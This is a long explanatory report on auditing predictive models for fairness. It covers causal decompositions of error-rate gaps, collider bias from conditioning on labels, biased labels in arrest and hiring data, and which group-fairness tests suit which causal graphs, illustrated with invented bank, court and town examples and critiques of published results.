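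However, the size of each part depends on the order of the steps. Zhang and Bareinboim's technical report gives four versions of the formula, and the parts add up to the same gap in each. For the bank that refuses one in nine steady earners in group 1 and has equal true positive rates, the direct part is −7.4 points if the auditor applies group 1's rule to group 0's repayers. It is −8.3 points if the auditor compares the two rules on group 1's repayers, because more of them have steady income. An auditor who reports a direct effect should say which group's repayers it describes.

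A more serious limitation is that the spurious part mixes collider bias with ordinary confounding. Suppose again that 60% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 have steady income, so the original screen has equal error rates. Suppose also that this difference arises because group 0 happens to be older, not because group membership affects income. All three parts are then zero, but the spurious part is zero only because the confounding, which favours group 0, exactly offsets the collider bias, which favours group 1.

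Running the same decomposition on everyone in each group, without holding the label fixed, is one way to separate confounding from the collider's effect. In this example the spurious part would then be −10 points, all of it confounding. A referee in the NIPS reviews asked for this kind of contrast and questioned whether conditioning on Y was a good idea at all. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (2021) instead divides a disparity path by path. It notes, when extending the method to equalized odds, that Y is a collider and belongs to the conditioning set. It introduces the term "spouse" for two variables that influence the same third variable, as wealth and income both influence repayment. A division by paths could in principle list the route through the collider separately from the confounding.

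### Experiments with simulated and real data

Zhang and Bareinboim first tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the causal model and could calculate every part of the false positive gap. They trained one predictor for accuracy alone, a second with the gap limited to half its original size, and a third with each of the three parts limited to half.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Gap | Direct part | Indirect and spurious parts combined |
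|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy alone | 90.4% | −0.476 | 0.381 | −0.857 |
| Gap halved | 90.4% | −0.238 | 0.620 | −0.858 |
| Each part halved | 90.1% | −0.238 | 0.191 | −0.430 |

Halving the gap raised the direct part from 0.381 to 0.620. The other two parts together hardly changed, so the second predictor reduced its gap entirely by using the protected attribute more. The third predictor had the same gap with half the direct part and lost only 0.3 points of accuracy.

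The equations printed in the technical report cannot be the ones that produced these numbers. They make the two groups equally large and give 18% of each a positive label, so the people with negative labels in each group make up 41% of the population. With a gap of 47.6 points, the predictor must be wrong about at least 47.6% of the people with negative labels in one group. Those errors alone would limit its accuracy to 80.5%, well below the reported 90.4%. The qualitative point does not depend on these numbers, because the invented bank also closed its gap by using group membership.

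In a smaller simulation in the technical report, Zhang and Bareinboim trained a predictor that was nearly counterfactually fair, where counterfactually fair means that a person's prediction would be the same if their group were different. Its direct part was −0.102 and its indirect part was 0.096, so the two nearly cancelled. Limiting the total effect of group membership had therefore allowed substantial effects along both routes.

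The second experiment used ProPublica's data on Black and white defendants to train new predictors of reoffending, rather than to decompose the gap in the COMPAS score itself. With race, prior convictions and demographic traits as inputs, a predictor trained for accuracy alone was right 74.6% of the time and had a gap of −0.077. Limiting the size of the gap to 0.01 shrank it to −0.005 and lowered accuracy to 73.7%.

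Their method could not estimate the direct part for either predictor, so they removed prior convictions from the inputs and trained both again. The direct part was then −0.066 for the predictor without a limit on the gap and 0.015 for the predictor with one. A third predictor, for which they limited the direct part itself, had a direct part of −0.001 and an accuracy of 72.1%.

This is weak evidence that equalizing error rates leaves direct discrimination in place. The remaining effect of 0.015 is only slightly above the 0.01 limit Zhang and Bareinboim had set for direct discrimination, and they give no margin of error. The gap of −0.077 also has the opposite sign to ProPublica's, meaning Black non-reoffenders had the lower false positive rate. Zhang and Bareinboim do not explain the reversal.

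### Why prior convictions blocked the estimate

To estimate the parts from data, the auditor has to find a set of variables to hold fixed that meets what they call an explanation criterion. The set must include every input that neither race nor the outcome affects. It must exclude any variable on a causal path from race or the outcome to the other inputs, and any effect of such a variable. It must also block every non-causal path from race or the outcome to those other inputs.

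Prior convictions make the last condition impossible to meet. They directly influence reoffending, so the graph contains the path Y ← W, which has no intermediate variable that an auditor could hold fixed to block it. The same problem arises with any input that group membership affects and that directly influences the label. Such inputs are often among the most useful for prediction, so meeting the criterion can reduce accuracy.

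But estimating the direct part did not require dropping prior convictions. Zhang and Bareinboim present their criterion as sufficient but not necessary for estimation. The direct part in their formula concerns white defendants with their prior convictions and age unchanged, and the data already contain both. Anyone who can run the predictor can switch the race input for those defendants, run it again and compare the results. The rest of the gap is the sum of the indirect and spurious parts. This works for predictors that the auditor has trained, but not for a commercial score that outsiders cannot run.

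Separating the indirect part from the spurious part is harder. An invented court has 100 white and 100 Black defendants, of whom 20 and 50, respectively, have prior convictions. Heavier policing of Black people causes the whole difference in prior convictions. In both groups, 60% of defendants with prior convictions reoffend, as do 20% of those without. A predictor flags everyone with prior convictions, without using race. Among non-reoffenders, it flags 8 of 72 white defendants (11.1%) and 20 of 60 Black defendants (33.3%), a gap of 22.2 points.

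To divide this gap, the auditor needs to know how many of the 72 white non-reoffenders would have had prior convictions if they had been Black. The records do not contain this number, because nobody appears in them as both white and Black. The number depends on whether the white defendants who have convictions would also have had them under heavier policing.

| Share of white defendants with convictions who would also have them if Black | Rate 3 | Indirect part (points) | Spurious part (points) |
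|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44.4% | +33.3 | −11.1 |
| Half | 50.0% | +38.9 | −16.7 |
| None | 55.6% | +44.4 | −22.2 |

The first row is probably the most realistic, but all three are consistent with the same records. More generally, a quantity is unidentifiable if two causal models with the same graph and the same observed probabilities give it different values, and more data of the same kind will not determine it (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020, *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*).

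The spurious part is negative in every row. The example has no confounding, so all of it comes from conditioning on the label, reoffending. Prior convictions are a collider, caused by both race and a person's other circumstances, and reoffending is a descendant of that collider. The predictor's flag rate is 30 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants overall, but only 22.2 points higher among those who do not reoffend, so conditioning on reoffending hides part of the effect of policing in this court.

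### Bounds

The table also shows that the records limit the indirect part to between 33.3 and 44.4 points, which is enough to establish that policing raises the false positive rate of Black defendants. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a general method for finding such ranges. An algorithm first searches for causal graphs that fit the data, and the analyst discards those that conflict with background knowledge. A second algorithm then generates thousands of complete causal models that agree with the graph and the data, and computes the chosen measure in each. The result is an interval that contains 95% of those values.

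They applied the method to the COMPAS scores, treating a score above 5 as positive. Their measures break down the difference between whole groups without conditioning on reoffending, so they do not split ProPublica's false positive gap. The method could also bound the parts of an error-rate gap, because it works for any counterfactual probability.

For race, the interval for the spurious part ran from 23.5 to 27.7 percentage points, while the direct and indirect parts were exactly zero. The zeros follow from the graph, which has no arrow from race to prior convictions, the charge or the score, so every association with race must come from unobserved common causes. With the other two parts at zero, the spurious part must equal the observed difference of 25.4 points, so the interval adds almost nothing to a simple comparison of the groups.

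Zhang and Bareinboim's 2018 graph does have an arrow from race to prior convictions, so an analyst who used it could classify some of the same difference as indirect. A NIPS reviewer had already asked whether it was reasonable to assume no unmeasured confounders in that graph. Rho and colleagues allow for such confounders, but warn that their findings depend on the graph being correct.

The intervals were wide for effects that the graph did not determine. The indirect effect of sex was between −5.8 and +17.4 points, and the direct effect of being over 30 was between −23.5 and +0.1. The second interval suggests that older defendants get lower scores because of their age, but gives little indication of how much lower.

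Rho and colleagues also argue that a spurious effect can be unfair. If the unobserved common cause is where people live, for example, a score may rely on a defendant's inferred postcode and so disadvantage Black defendants. A large spurious part therefore does not show that a predictor is fair, even when none of it comes from collider bias.

### The outcome without the decision

In practice, a court's or bank's decision often changes the label, which this report has so far treated as unaffected by the decision. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high score, the defendant has little opportunity to reoffend, so an audit may record a false positive even if the defendant would have reoffended if released.

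Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) address this in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* with a criterion called counterfactual equalized odds. It replaces Y with Y⁰, the outcome a person would have had without the intervention, and requires the prediction to be independent of A given Y⁰. For a court, the counterfactual false positive rate is the share predicted to reoffend among people who would not have reoffended if released. "Counterfactual" here refers to a different decision, not to a different race as in Zhang and Bareinboim's thought experiments.

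Mishler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a school district that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. Without a tutor, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail. Of the students who needed a tutor, 60% in the minority and 40% in the majority received one. A new predictor satisfies ordinary equalized odds because, in both groups, it identifies 80% of the students who fail and wrongly flags 10% of those who pass. But some students in the data passed only because they had a tutor, and the predictor flags them at the same 10% rate as others who passed. If tutoring works for half of the students who need and receive it, the predictor identifies 59% of the minority students who need help and 66% of the majority students who do, even though its error rates on the recorded outcome are equal.

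Nobody can observe Y⁰ for people who received the intervention, so estimating these rates requires three assumptions. Each person's recorded outcome must be the outcome under the decision they received, and decisions about other people must not affect it. Everyone must have had some chance of receiving no intervention. Among people with the same group, score and recorded characteristics, the decision must be unrelated to Y⁰. An auditor can then use people who had no intervention to estimate everyone's chance of a bad outcome without intervention, and weight each person accordingly. For example, a detained defendant with an estimated 70% chance of not reoffending if released counts as 0.7 of a non-reoffender. The third assumption is doubtful for courts, because judges' decisions may depend on things they see in the courtroom that are never recorded in the data.

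Counterfactual equalized odds uses a label that the decision can't influence, which solves the problem Mishler and colleagues designed it for but not the collider problem. The label in the loan example already serves as Y⁰, because it records what would happen if every applicant received a loan. Family wealth and income both influence Y⁰, so conditioning on Y⁰ opens the same path as before, and the screen violates counterfactual equalized odds by the same 8.3 points. Mishler and colleagues also say that a system has a "discriminatory disparate impact" if its decisions depend on group membership among people with the same Y⁰. By that definition, the bank's lending has a discriminatory disparate impact even though the bank ignores group membership.

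## Hiring and income data: labels that record biased decisions

The invented bank and the invented court had accurate records of who repaid and who reoffended. Real labels often record what somebody else did about a person. An arrest record depends on whether the person committed an offence and on whether the police caught them, and a callback from an employer depends on the applicant's skills and on the employer's preferences. If group membership affects the second part, the graph is

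features → true behaviour → recorded label ← A

The recorded label is then a collider even if the groups behave identically.

There is evidence of this for some offences. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing are not a major factor.

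### Equal offending, unequal arrests

An invented town has two groups of 1,000 people, and half of each group has a risk factor. A predictor flags everyone with the risk factor and nobody else. In both groups, 60% of people with the risk factor and 20% of people without it commit an offence. The police catch 40% of offenders in group 0 and 80% in group 1, and never arrest an innocent person.

| | Offended, arrested | Offended, not arrested | Did not offend |
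|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, flagged | 120 | 180 | 200 |
| Group 0, not flagged | 40 | 60 | 400 |
| Group 1, flagged | 240 | 60 | 200 |
| Group 1, not flagged | 80 | 20 | 400 |

An auditor who knew who had offended would find a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 33.3% in both groups. An auditor who has only arrest records finds the same true positive rates, but false positive rates of 45.2% in group 0 (380 of 840) and 38.2% in group 1 (260 of 680). The predictor looks harsher on group 0, which the police treat more leniently, because 240 of that group's 840 apparent non-offenders did offend, and the predictor flagged 180 of them.

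Only one of the two rates is wrong, which follows from Nguyen and colleagues' result about effects that multiply. The chance of an arrest is the chance of offending times the chance of getting caught, so looking only at people with an arrest creates no association between group and prediction. The chance of having no arrest is not a product of this kind. But the true positive rate is correct only because the police catch flagged and unflagged offenders equally often within each group. If they caught 90% of flagged offenders and 50% of unflagged offenders in group 1, that group's true positive rate on arrest records would be 84%.

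Better labels would remove the gap in the town, but the loan screen had a gap even with perfect labels, because group membership influenced repayment itself through wealth. An auditor who sees only group, features and recorded label cannot tell which case applies, since both contain the path A → Y ← X. Comparing the share flagged, which is 50% in both groups, avoids the problem in both cases.

### Which test fits which graph

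Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out when a comparison between groups can establish that a predictor is counterfactually fair. They divide the features into those affected by A and those not affected by it. A counterfactually fair predictor can depend only on the unaffected features. Whether a group comparison can establish counterfactual fairness therefore depends on whether those features are associated with A in the data, and on what an auditor has to hold fixed to remove the association.

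| Problem with the data | Path between A and the unaffected features | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | A → recorded label ← true behaviour ← unaffected features | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | A → selection ← label ← unaffected features | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the features | A → selection ← unaffected features | Calibration |

The invented town is an example of measurement error. The recorded label is a collider that blocks the path between group and prediction, so a counterfactually fair predictor selects equal shares of each group. Equalized odds compares error rates within that label, which conditions on the collider and opens the path.

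With selection on the label, both the label and group membership influence who appears in the dataset, as when a hospital has data only on patients who had lab work. Everyone in the data has already passed the selection, so the path is open before the auditor conditions on anything, and demographic parity fails. The label is in the middle of a chain on this path, or of a fork if the arrow between label and features points the other way. Either way, conditioning on the label blocks the path, so equalized odds is the right test. Holding the label fixed therefore removes an association here, whereas it creates one in the other case.

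When selection depends on the features, as when a bank's records cover only the people who chose to deal with it, the label is not on the open path. The route from A to the label runs through the unaffected features, so people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label in both groups. Anthis and Veitch conclude that a counterfactually fair predictor meets calibration, which requires that people with the same prediction have positive labels equally often in each group. A score that accurately measures each person's probability of a positive label meets this requirement. A yes-or-no prediction can fail it, because the approved members of two groups may have different mixes of features. Coots and colleagues described this problem, called inframarginality, for lenders.

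Besides a correct graph, the theorem requires that no outside factor influence both A and the features, or both A and the label. The association between A and the label must also be "purely spurious", which Anthis and Veitch define to mean that, within a group, the features A affects add no information about the label once the unaffected features are known. Prior convictions violate this demanding condition if race affects them through policing and they also influence whether someone reoffends.

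The last assumption is faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. A lender who approved steady earners in group 0 and people *without* steady income in group 1 would approve half of each group at the invented bank. This would satisfy demographic parity, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) responds to a general claim that the two criteria are equivalent, and shows that a predictor can easily satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair.

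Failing the matching test is therefore stronger evidence than passing it. If the graph is right, a counterfactually fair predictor must pass (apart from the difficulty with calibration), whether or not faithfulness holds. Inferring counterfactual fairness from a pass requires faithfulness. Anthis and Veitch suggest that developers could achieve counterfactual fairness by training a predictor to meet the matching test, but a predictor trained to equalize a statistic is the kind most likely to do so by cancellation, which is how the bank that discriminated in both directions satisfied equalized odds.

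It is also unclear which features count as unaffected. Anthis and Veitch ask whether the white counterpart of a Black defendant would have grown up in the same majority-Black neighbourhood, but they do not try to answer the question.

### Three biases planted in income data

To check the theorem, Anthis and Veitch used the Adult dataset, US census records that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They invented a protected attribute, A, and set it to 1 for a random half of the people. For those people, they changed the recorded race to "Other" with probability 0.8, so that A affected one of the features. They then made three biased versions of the data, each with a different bias applied to people with A = 1. The first introduced errors in their labels with probability 0.8. The second left people out depending on their label, with probability 0.5, and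 the third left people out depending on their features, with probability 0.8.

They built the counterfactually fair predictor from an ordinary predictor that used both the features and A. For each person, they ran it once with A = 0 and once with A = 1, then averaged the two outputs, weighting each by that group's share of the population. They proved that this average is counterfactually fair if the association between A and the label is purely spurious.

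| Planted bias | Demographic-parity difference | Equalized-odds difference | Calibration difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the label | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the features | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, only the matching test gives a difference close to zero. Under measurement error, an auditor who compared error rates would find a gap of nine percentage points in a predictor that is fair by construction. Under selection on the label, the same auditor would correctly clear the predictor, but one who compared the shares selected would wrongly report a difference of 13 points.

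Measurement error also distorted accuracy. On the biased labels, the counterfactually fair predictor was right 77.0% of the time and the ordinary one 82.8%. On the original data the order reversed, at 82.0% and 80.3%. A developer with only the biased labels would probably have discarded the better predictor. (A predictor trained on the original data reached 86.7%.)

This experiment confirms the theorem under conditions that Anthis and Veitch set up to match it. It doesn't show how often real datasets have one of these three graphs, and a real dataset could easily combine measurement error with selection.

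### Callbacks corrected with a hiring experiment

Nobody can tell from ordinary hiring records how many decisions discrimination changed, because if younger applicants received more callbacks, they may also have been better qualified. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using data from an audit study, in which researchers send out fictitious applications and vary the trait of interest. In that study, Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The applicants were designed to have comparable skills but different ages, so without discrimination their callback rates should have been equal. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

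Once the number of labels to correct was set, Sariola and colleagues chose which ones by estimating how much age mattered for each résumé, using a method called virtual twins. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict callbacks from the résumé and the applicant's age group. They then ran it twice on each résumé, once with the applicant listed as younger and once as older. The difference between the two predicted chances of a callback is the estimated benefit of being young. Their algorithm finds the younger applicant with the largest estimated benefit among those who got callbacks, and changes that applicant's label to "no callback". It also changes one older applicant's label from "no callback" to "callback", and repeats both steps until the two groups' callback rates are equal.

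The algorithm as printed picks the older applicant with the *smallest* estimated benefit from being young. This contradicts the stated aim of changing labels where age was decisive, because an older applicant who lost a callback through age discrimination should have a large estimated benefit. It may be only a misprint, but if the code does the same, it changed the labels of the wrong older applicants.

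Sariola and colleagues then trained new predictors of callbacks and had each select the top 16% of applicants. They also applied a common remedy for bias, equalizing the callback rates in the training data, by randomly deleting older applicants without a callback. The gaps below are for random forests, and a positive gap means younger applicants had the higher false positive rate.

| Training data | Labels used for the audit | False positive gap (points) |
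|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Recorded | +3.8 |
| Callback rates equalized | Recorded | −3.1 |
| Callback rates equalized | Corrected | +4.2 |
| Labels corrected | Corrected | +1.7 |

The remedy seems to overcorrect and favour older applicants when measured on the recorded labels, but the same predictor favours younger applicants on the corrected labels. For a neural network, the gap on corrected labels was 9.5 points, the source of the paper's headline figure of roughly 10%. Training on corrected labels reduced the random forest's gap by 60%, from 4.2 to 1.7 points. It also lowered AUC, a measure of how well a predictor ranks applicants, by about one point. The predictors were already weak when trained on unaltered data, with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

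Results on the two sets of labels diverged further when Sariola and colleagues resampled the data to make it more biased. When they roughly doubled the original difference in callback rates, the random forest's gap was −3.8 points on recorded labels and +13.3 on corrected ones. In another test, they had 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones speak Spanish, a skill that employers rewarded. The neural network's gap was then −11 points on recorded labels and +27 on corrected ones.

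These shifts are larger than the method, as described, can produce. Equalizing callback rates across the whole dataset takes about 408 corrections in each age group, or 2% of all labels. Even if the predictor had selected all 816 of those applicants, the corrections would raise the false positive rate of younger applicants by at most 3.6 points and lower that of older applicants by at most 1.9. The gap could therefore move by at most 5.5 points, but the reported move, from −3.1 to +4.2, is 7.3. The gap could still change sign within that limit, so the qualitative finding may hold, but the size of the shifts needs an explanation.

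A simpler check would not need corrected labels. The audit study made résumés comparable across ages, and employers' prejudice then affected the recorded label, so the measurement-error graph applies. By Anthis and Veitch's theorem, the auditor should then compare the share of each age group that the predictor selects. Sariola and colleagues report false positive gaps but not those shares. Only 16% of applicants got a callback, so the false positive rate on recorded labels is close to the share selected, and a gap of −3.1 points suggests that the predictor selected older applicants slightly more often. If it did, the corrected labels, rather than the recorded ones, give the misleading answer here.

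Image data allow a cleaner demonstration because researchers can corrupt labels they know are correct. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline regions of a picture. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, raising the corruption level from 50% to 75% reduced the performance gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured on the corrupted labels, but increased it from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured on the clean labels.

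### Bounds when the amount of label error is unknown

Most auditors have neither clean labels nor an experiment. They can still ask how much label error it would take to overturn a finding, which is called sensitivity analysis. Fogliato and colleagues developed a version for risk scores in which the only errors are hidden reoffenders, people who reoffended without an arrest. Removing them from the recorded non-reoffenders gives the true false positive rate:

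(recorded false positives − hidden reoffenders rated higher risk) / (recorded non-reoffenders − all hidden reoffenders)

The auditor assumes a total number of hidden reoffenders but does not know how many of them the score rated as higher risk. The true rate is lowest if the score rated all of them that way and highest if it rated none that way, so these two cases give its bounds.

Fogliato and colleagues used COMPAS to examine a popular defence of the score, that its error-rate gaps result from different reoffending rates. Suppose that Black and white defendants reoffended equally often, and that white defendants had fewer new arrests (39% against 51%) only because the police missed more of their offences. About 12% of white defendants, or 294 of the 2,454 in ProPublica's data, would then have reoffended without being arrested. For simplicity, Fogliato and colleagues also assume that there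 were no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants are correct, though they call both assumptions implausible. Their formulas then give these ranges for ProPublica's counts.

| | White, on arrest records | White, possible true values | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 4.6% to 29.2% | 44.9% |
| True positive rate | 52.3% | 40.1% to 63.4% | 72.0% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 59.1% | 59.1% to 93.6% | 63.0% |

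Neither error-rate gap can close, even though the base rates are now equal. Equal error rates would then require COMPAS to rate the same share of each group as higher risk, which it did not.

The false positive gap would be smaller than recorded only if COMPAS had rated fewer than 23.5% of the hidden reoffenders as higher risk. The true positive gap would be smaller only if it had rated more than 52.3% of them as higher risk. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one gap must be at least as large as in the arrest records. If COMPAS had rated hidden reoffenders just as it rated those with an arrest, the true positive gap would stay the same and the false positive gap would grow from 21.4 to 28.5 points.

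Tests that condition on the prediction can be much more sensitive. COMPAS passes a standard test of whether Black and white defendants with the same score reoffend equally often. Fogliato and colleagues found that 20 hidden white reoffenders, all with a score of 8, would be enough to make COMPAS fail.

### Which metrics tolerate label error

Deriving such formulas by hand for every metric and every kind of error is slow. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) automated the work in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The auditor draws a causal graph of how the recorded label arose and sets a maximum share of wrong labels. A solver then searches all causal models that agree with the graph and the data, and returns bounds on the chosen metric. Under the assumptions of Fogliato and colleagues, the method reproduced their bounds for a predictor trained on the COMPAS data.

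The bounds can depend heavily on a single assumption. If the only errors are offenders the police missed, and within each group they missed flagged and unflagged offenders equally often, the recorded true positive rate is exactly right, however many they missed. The invented town met both conditions. If the only errors are false arrests, and these are unrelated to the prediction among innocent people of the same group, the recorded false positive rate is exactly right. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption of this kind gives a false sense of security, and they advise auditors to run the analysis with few assumptions first.

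They then applied the method to 14 standard fairness datasets. They trained logistic regressions, naive Bayes models and decision trees on each dataset to satisfy a fairness metric, and computed how badly the predictors could violate it if the data contained a given amount of bias. The biases were label error, people missing from the data, and policies of the decision maker that change outcomes, such as a bank's interest rates. Demographic parity was the most robust metric on average. Equalized odds was less robust than parity of either error rate alone, because they measured it as the larger of the two gaps. Predictive parity was the most fragile. The order varied somewhat between datasets, and in several, parity of false negative rates was among the most fragile metrics.

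For a predictor trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult data, they allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. Within those limits, the upper bound on the violation reached the metric's maximum. Such small errors can matter this much because each error rate is calculated only over people in one group with one label. If people with a positive label in the smaller group make up 4% of the data, errors in 5% of all labels could affect every one of them. Real errors are unlikely to follow this worst-case pattern, but an auditor who wants to rule it out needs an argument about how the errors arose.

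*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) makes assumptions strong enough to recover the unobserved outcome behind biased decisions, then adds parameters for how far some of those assumptions fail. An analyst can vary the parameters to see when the conclusion changes. This gives narrower answers than a search over all possible errors, but the analyst must be able to defend the range used for each parameter.

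Much of demographic parity's robustness comes from not using the label, so label errors alone cannot change it. It can still be the wrong test. In Anthis and Veitch's data with selection on the label, it was the test that a counterfactually fair predictor failed, by 13 points.

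## Census income and insurance: which population differences produce error gaps

Even with correct labels and a representative sample, a predictor can make more errors in one group because its developer trained it badly, perhaps on too few examples from that group. Pfohl and colleagues rule out this explanation by studying the best possible predictor. If its error rates still differ between groups, the difference must come from the population.

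### The best possible predictor

Most predictors produce a score, R, and make a positive prediction when R reaches a threshold. The best possible score is the true share of positive labels among people with the same inputs. This is Pr(Y = 1 | X) for a predictor that uses only the features, X, and Pr(Y = 1 | X, A) for one that also uses group membership, A.

At the invented bank, 80% of steady earners in group 0 and 60% of those in group 1 repay. The best score from income alone is 0.7 for steady earners and 0.3 for everyone else. With group membership as a second input, the best scores for steady earners and everyone else are 0.8 and 0.4 in group 0, and 0.6 and 0.2 in group 1. At a threshold of 0.5, both predictors approve only steady earners. The bank's screen is already the best possible for its inputs, so more data of the same kind would not remove its 8.3-point gap.

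The approach assumes that predicting accurately for every group serves the goal of fairness. Pfohl and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable when the people at highest risk benefit most from an intervention and there is enough of it for everyone who qualifies. They add that even an accurate model can do harm, depending on what people use it for.

### What the label does in each graph

Pfohl and colleagues describe four simple ways groups can differ. In the graphs below, two-headed arrows again stand for unseen factors, and the prediction always depends on the features (X → Ŷ).

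| Name | What differs between groups | Graph | Effect of holding Y fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The features | A ↔ X → Y | Leaves the path from A to Ŷ open |
| Outcome shift | An unseen cause of the outcome | A ↔ Y ← X | Opens the path |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is | A ↔ Y → X | Blocks the path |
| Presentation shift | How the outcome shows in the features | A ↔ X ← Y | Leaves the path open |

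Under covariate shift, people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label in every group, but some features are more common in one group than in another. The path from group A to prediction Ŷ is A ↔ X → Ŷ, where X is the features. The label is an effect of X and does not lie on this path, so holding the label fixed cannot block the path completely.

Under outcome shift, the features have the same distribution in every group, but people with the same features have different outcomes because of a cause missing from the data. This makes the label a collider. In the loan screen, for example, the missing cause is family wealth.

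Under label shift, the label causes the features, as when a disease causes symptoms, and the groups differ only in how common the outcome is. Every path from group membership A to the features runs through the label Y, and Y is not a collider on any of these paths, so comparing people with the same label removes the association between group and prediction.

Under presentation shift, the outcome also causes the features, but the features for a given outcome differ between groups. The path A ↔ X → Ŷ does not pass through the label, so it stays open when we condition on the label.

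Two more graphs each combine two of these differences. In the graph with covariate shift and outcome shift, holding the label fixed leaves the covariate shift path open and opens another path through outcome shift. In the graph with label shift and presentation shift, holding the label fixed blocks the label shift path but leaves the presentation shift path open.

### The size of the gaps

Pfohl and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data with two equally large groups and a single numerical feature. Their settings are simple enough to calculate what error rates the best possible predictor would have at the threshold of 0.5 that they use. The table covers predictors that use only the feature. (The presentation-shift settings contain a misprinted symbol, which the last row treats as an average feature value.)

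| Difference | Share predicted positive, groups 0 and 1 | True positive rate, groups 0 and 1 | False positive rate, groups 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 2.3%, 50.0% | 4.4%, 59.6% | 1.4%, 40.4% |
| Outcome shift | 78.3%, 78.3% | 66.5%, 90.3% | 86.5%, 53.5% |
| Label shift | 14.1%, 39.8% | 71.8%, 71.8% | 7.7%, 7.7% |
| Presentation shift | 81.2%, 62.1% | 69.1%, 93.3% | 93.3%, 30.9% |

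Only label shift gives equal error rates. The covariate-shift row has the largest gap in true positive rates, 55 points, although the feature predicts the outcome in the same way for everyone. Members of group 0 tend to have lower values of the feature, so few of them reach the threshold, even among those whose label is positive, and this produces the gap without a collider.

Collecting better data can widen an error gap. Suppose the invented bank learned who has family wealth and approved everyone whose chance of repaying was at least one half, meaning anyone with steady income, family wealth or both. Group membership would then add no information about repayment, so the outcome shift would become covariate shift. The true positive rates would be 97.9% in group 0 and 90.6% in group 1, and the false positive rates would be 71.9% and 43.8%. The collider would no longer contribute to the gap,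 but the gap in false positive rates would be more than three times as large as before and in the opposite direction.

### Adding group membership as an input

Adding group membership as an input improves the predictor's best possible accuracy in every graph except covariate shift. It also makes a given score mean the same thing in every group. At the invented bank, the score of 0.7 based on income alone is too low for group 0 and too high for group 1, and adding group membership corrects both errors.

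Pfohl and colleagues call this property sufficiency, and Anthis and Veitch call it calibration. The best predictor with access to group membership satisfies it in all six graphs, but the best predictor without that access is guaranteed to satisfy it only under covariate shift.

The effect on error rates is the reverse. Under label shift, any predictor that uses only the features has equal error rates across groups, however badly it fits, but a predictor that also uses A may not. In the simulated label shift, 10% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 have a positive label, so a predictor that uses A requires stronger evidence to make a positive prediction in group 0. Its true positive rates are 46.1% in group 0 and 84.1% in group 1, compared with 71.8% in both groups for the predictor without A. It is also more accurate, at 88.6% compared with 86.1%, so a developer who pursued accuracy alone would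 create a 38-point gap in the one graph where the error rates would otherwise have been equal.

When group membership is an input, none of the six graphs guarantees that the best possible predictor will have equal error rates across groups. The rates can still be equal, because separate effects can cancel.

### When the data are a selected sample

Developers often train a predictor on a selected sample of people who differ from those it will be used on. The best predictor for the sample is also the best for the full population if selection is independent of the outcome among people with the same inputs. A predictor that uses both features and group membership meets this condition when selection depends only on those two things.

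If selection depends on the label alone, it distorts the scores in the same way in every group. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of people with a positive label and 40% of the rest, which doubles the odds of a positive label. The best score for someone whose true chance is 50% is then 67% in either group. In another, they kept 80% of people with a negative label in both groups, but only 50% of those with a positive label in group 0 and 25% in group 1. A true chance of 50% then becomes a score of 38% in group 0 and 24% in group 1. An auditor who had only the selected sample would see well-calibrated scores in both groups and could not detect the problem.

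According to Pfohl and colleagues, a predictor trained on selected data is guaranteed equal error rates in the full population only if the groups differ by label shift, the predictor does not use group membership, and selection does not depend on group membership. The last condition seems unnecessary. Under label shift, people with the same label have the same distribution of features in both groups, so any rule based on the features alone has equal error rates in the full population, however it was trained. Selection on group membership can mislead an auditor who sees only the selected sample, but in this graph only if the features also affect selection. Selection is then a collider, as in Anthis and Veitch's graph for selection on the features.

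### Controlled evaluation

Barocas, Guo and colleagues advise in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) that a comparison of groups meant as conclusive evidence has to account for every factor that can affect performance, because otherwise spurious correlations can look like real disparities. They consider most well-known comparisons exploratory for this reason. But an auditor cannot just control for everything, because controlling for a collider creates another spurious correlation. Pfohl likewise warns in *Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models* (2023), an early workshop version of the work on causal graphs, that an inappropriate control can produce misleading results and that choosing one requires knowledge of the subject.

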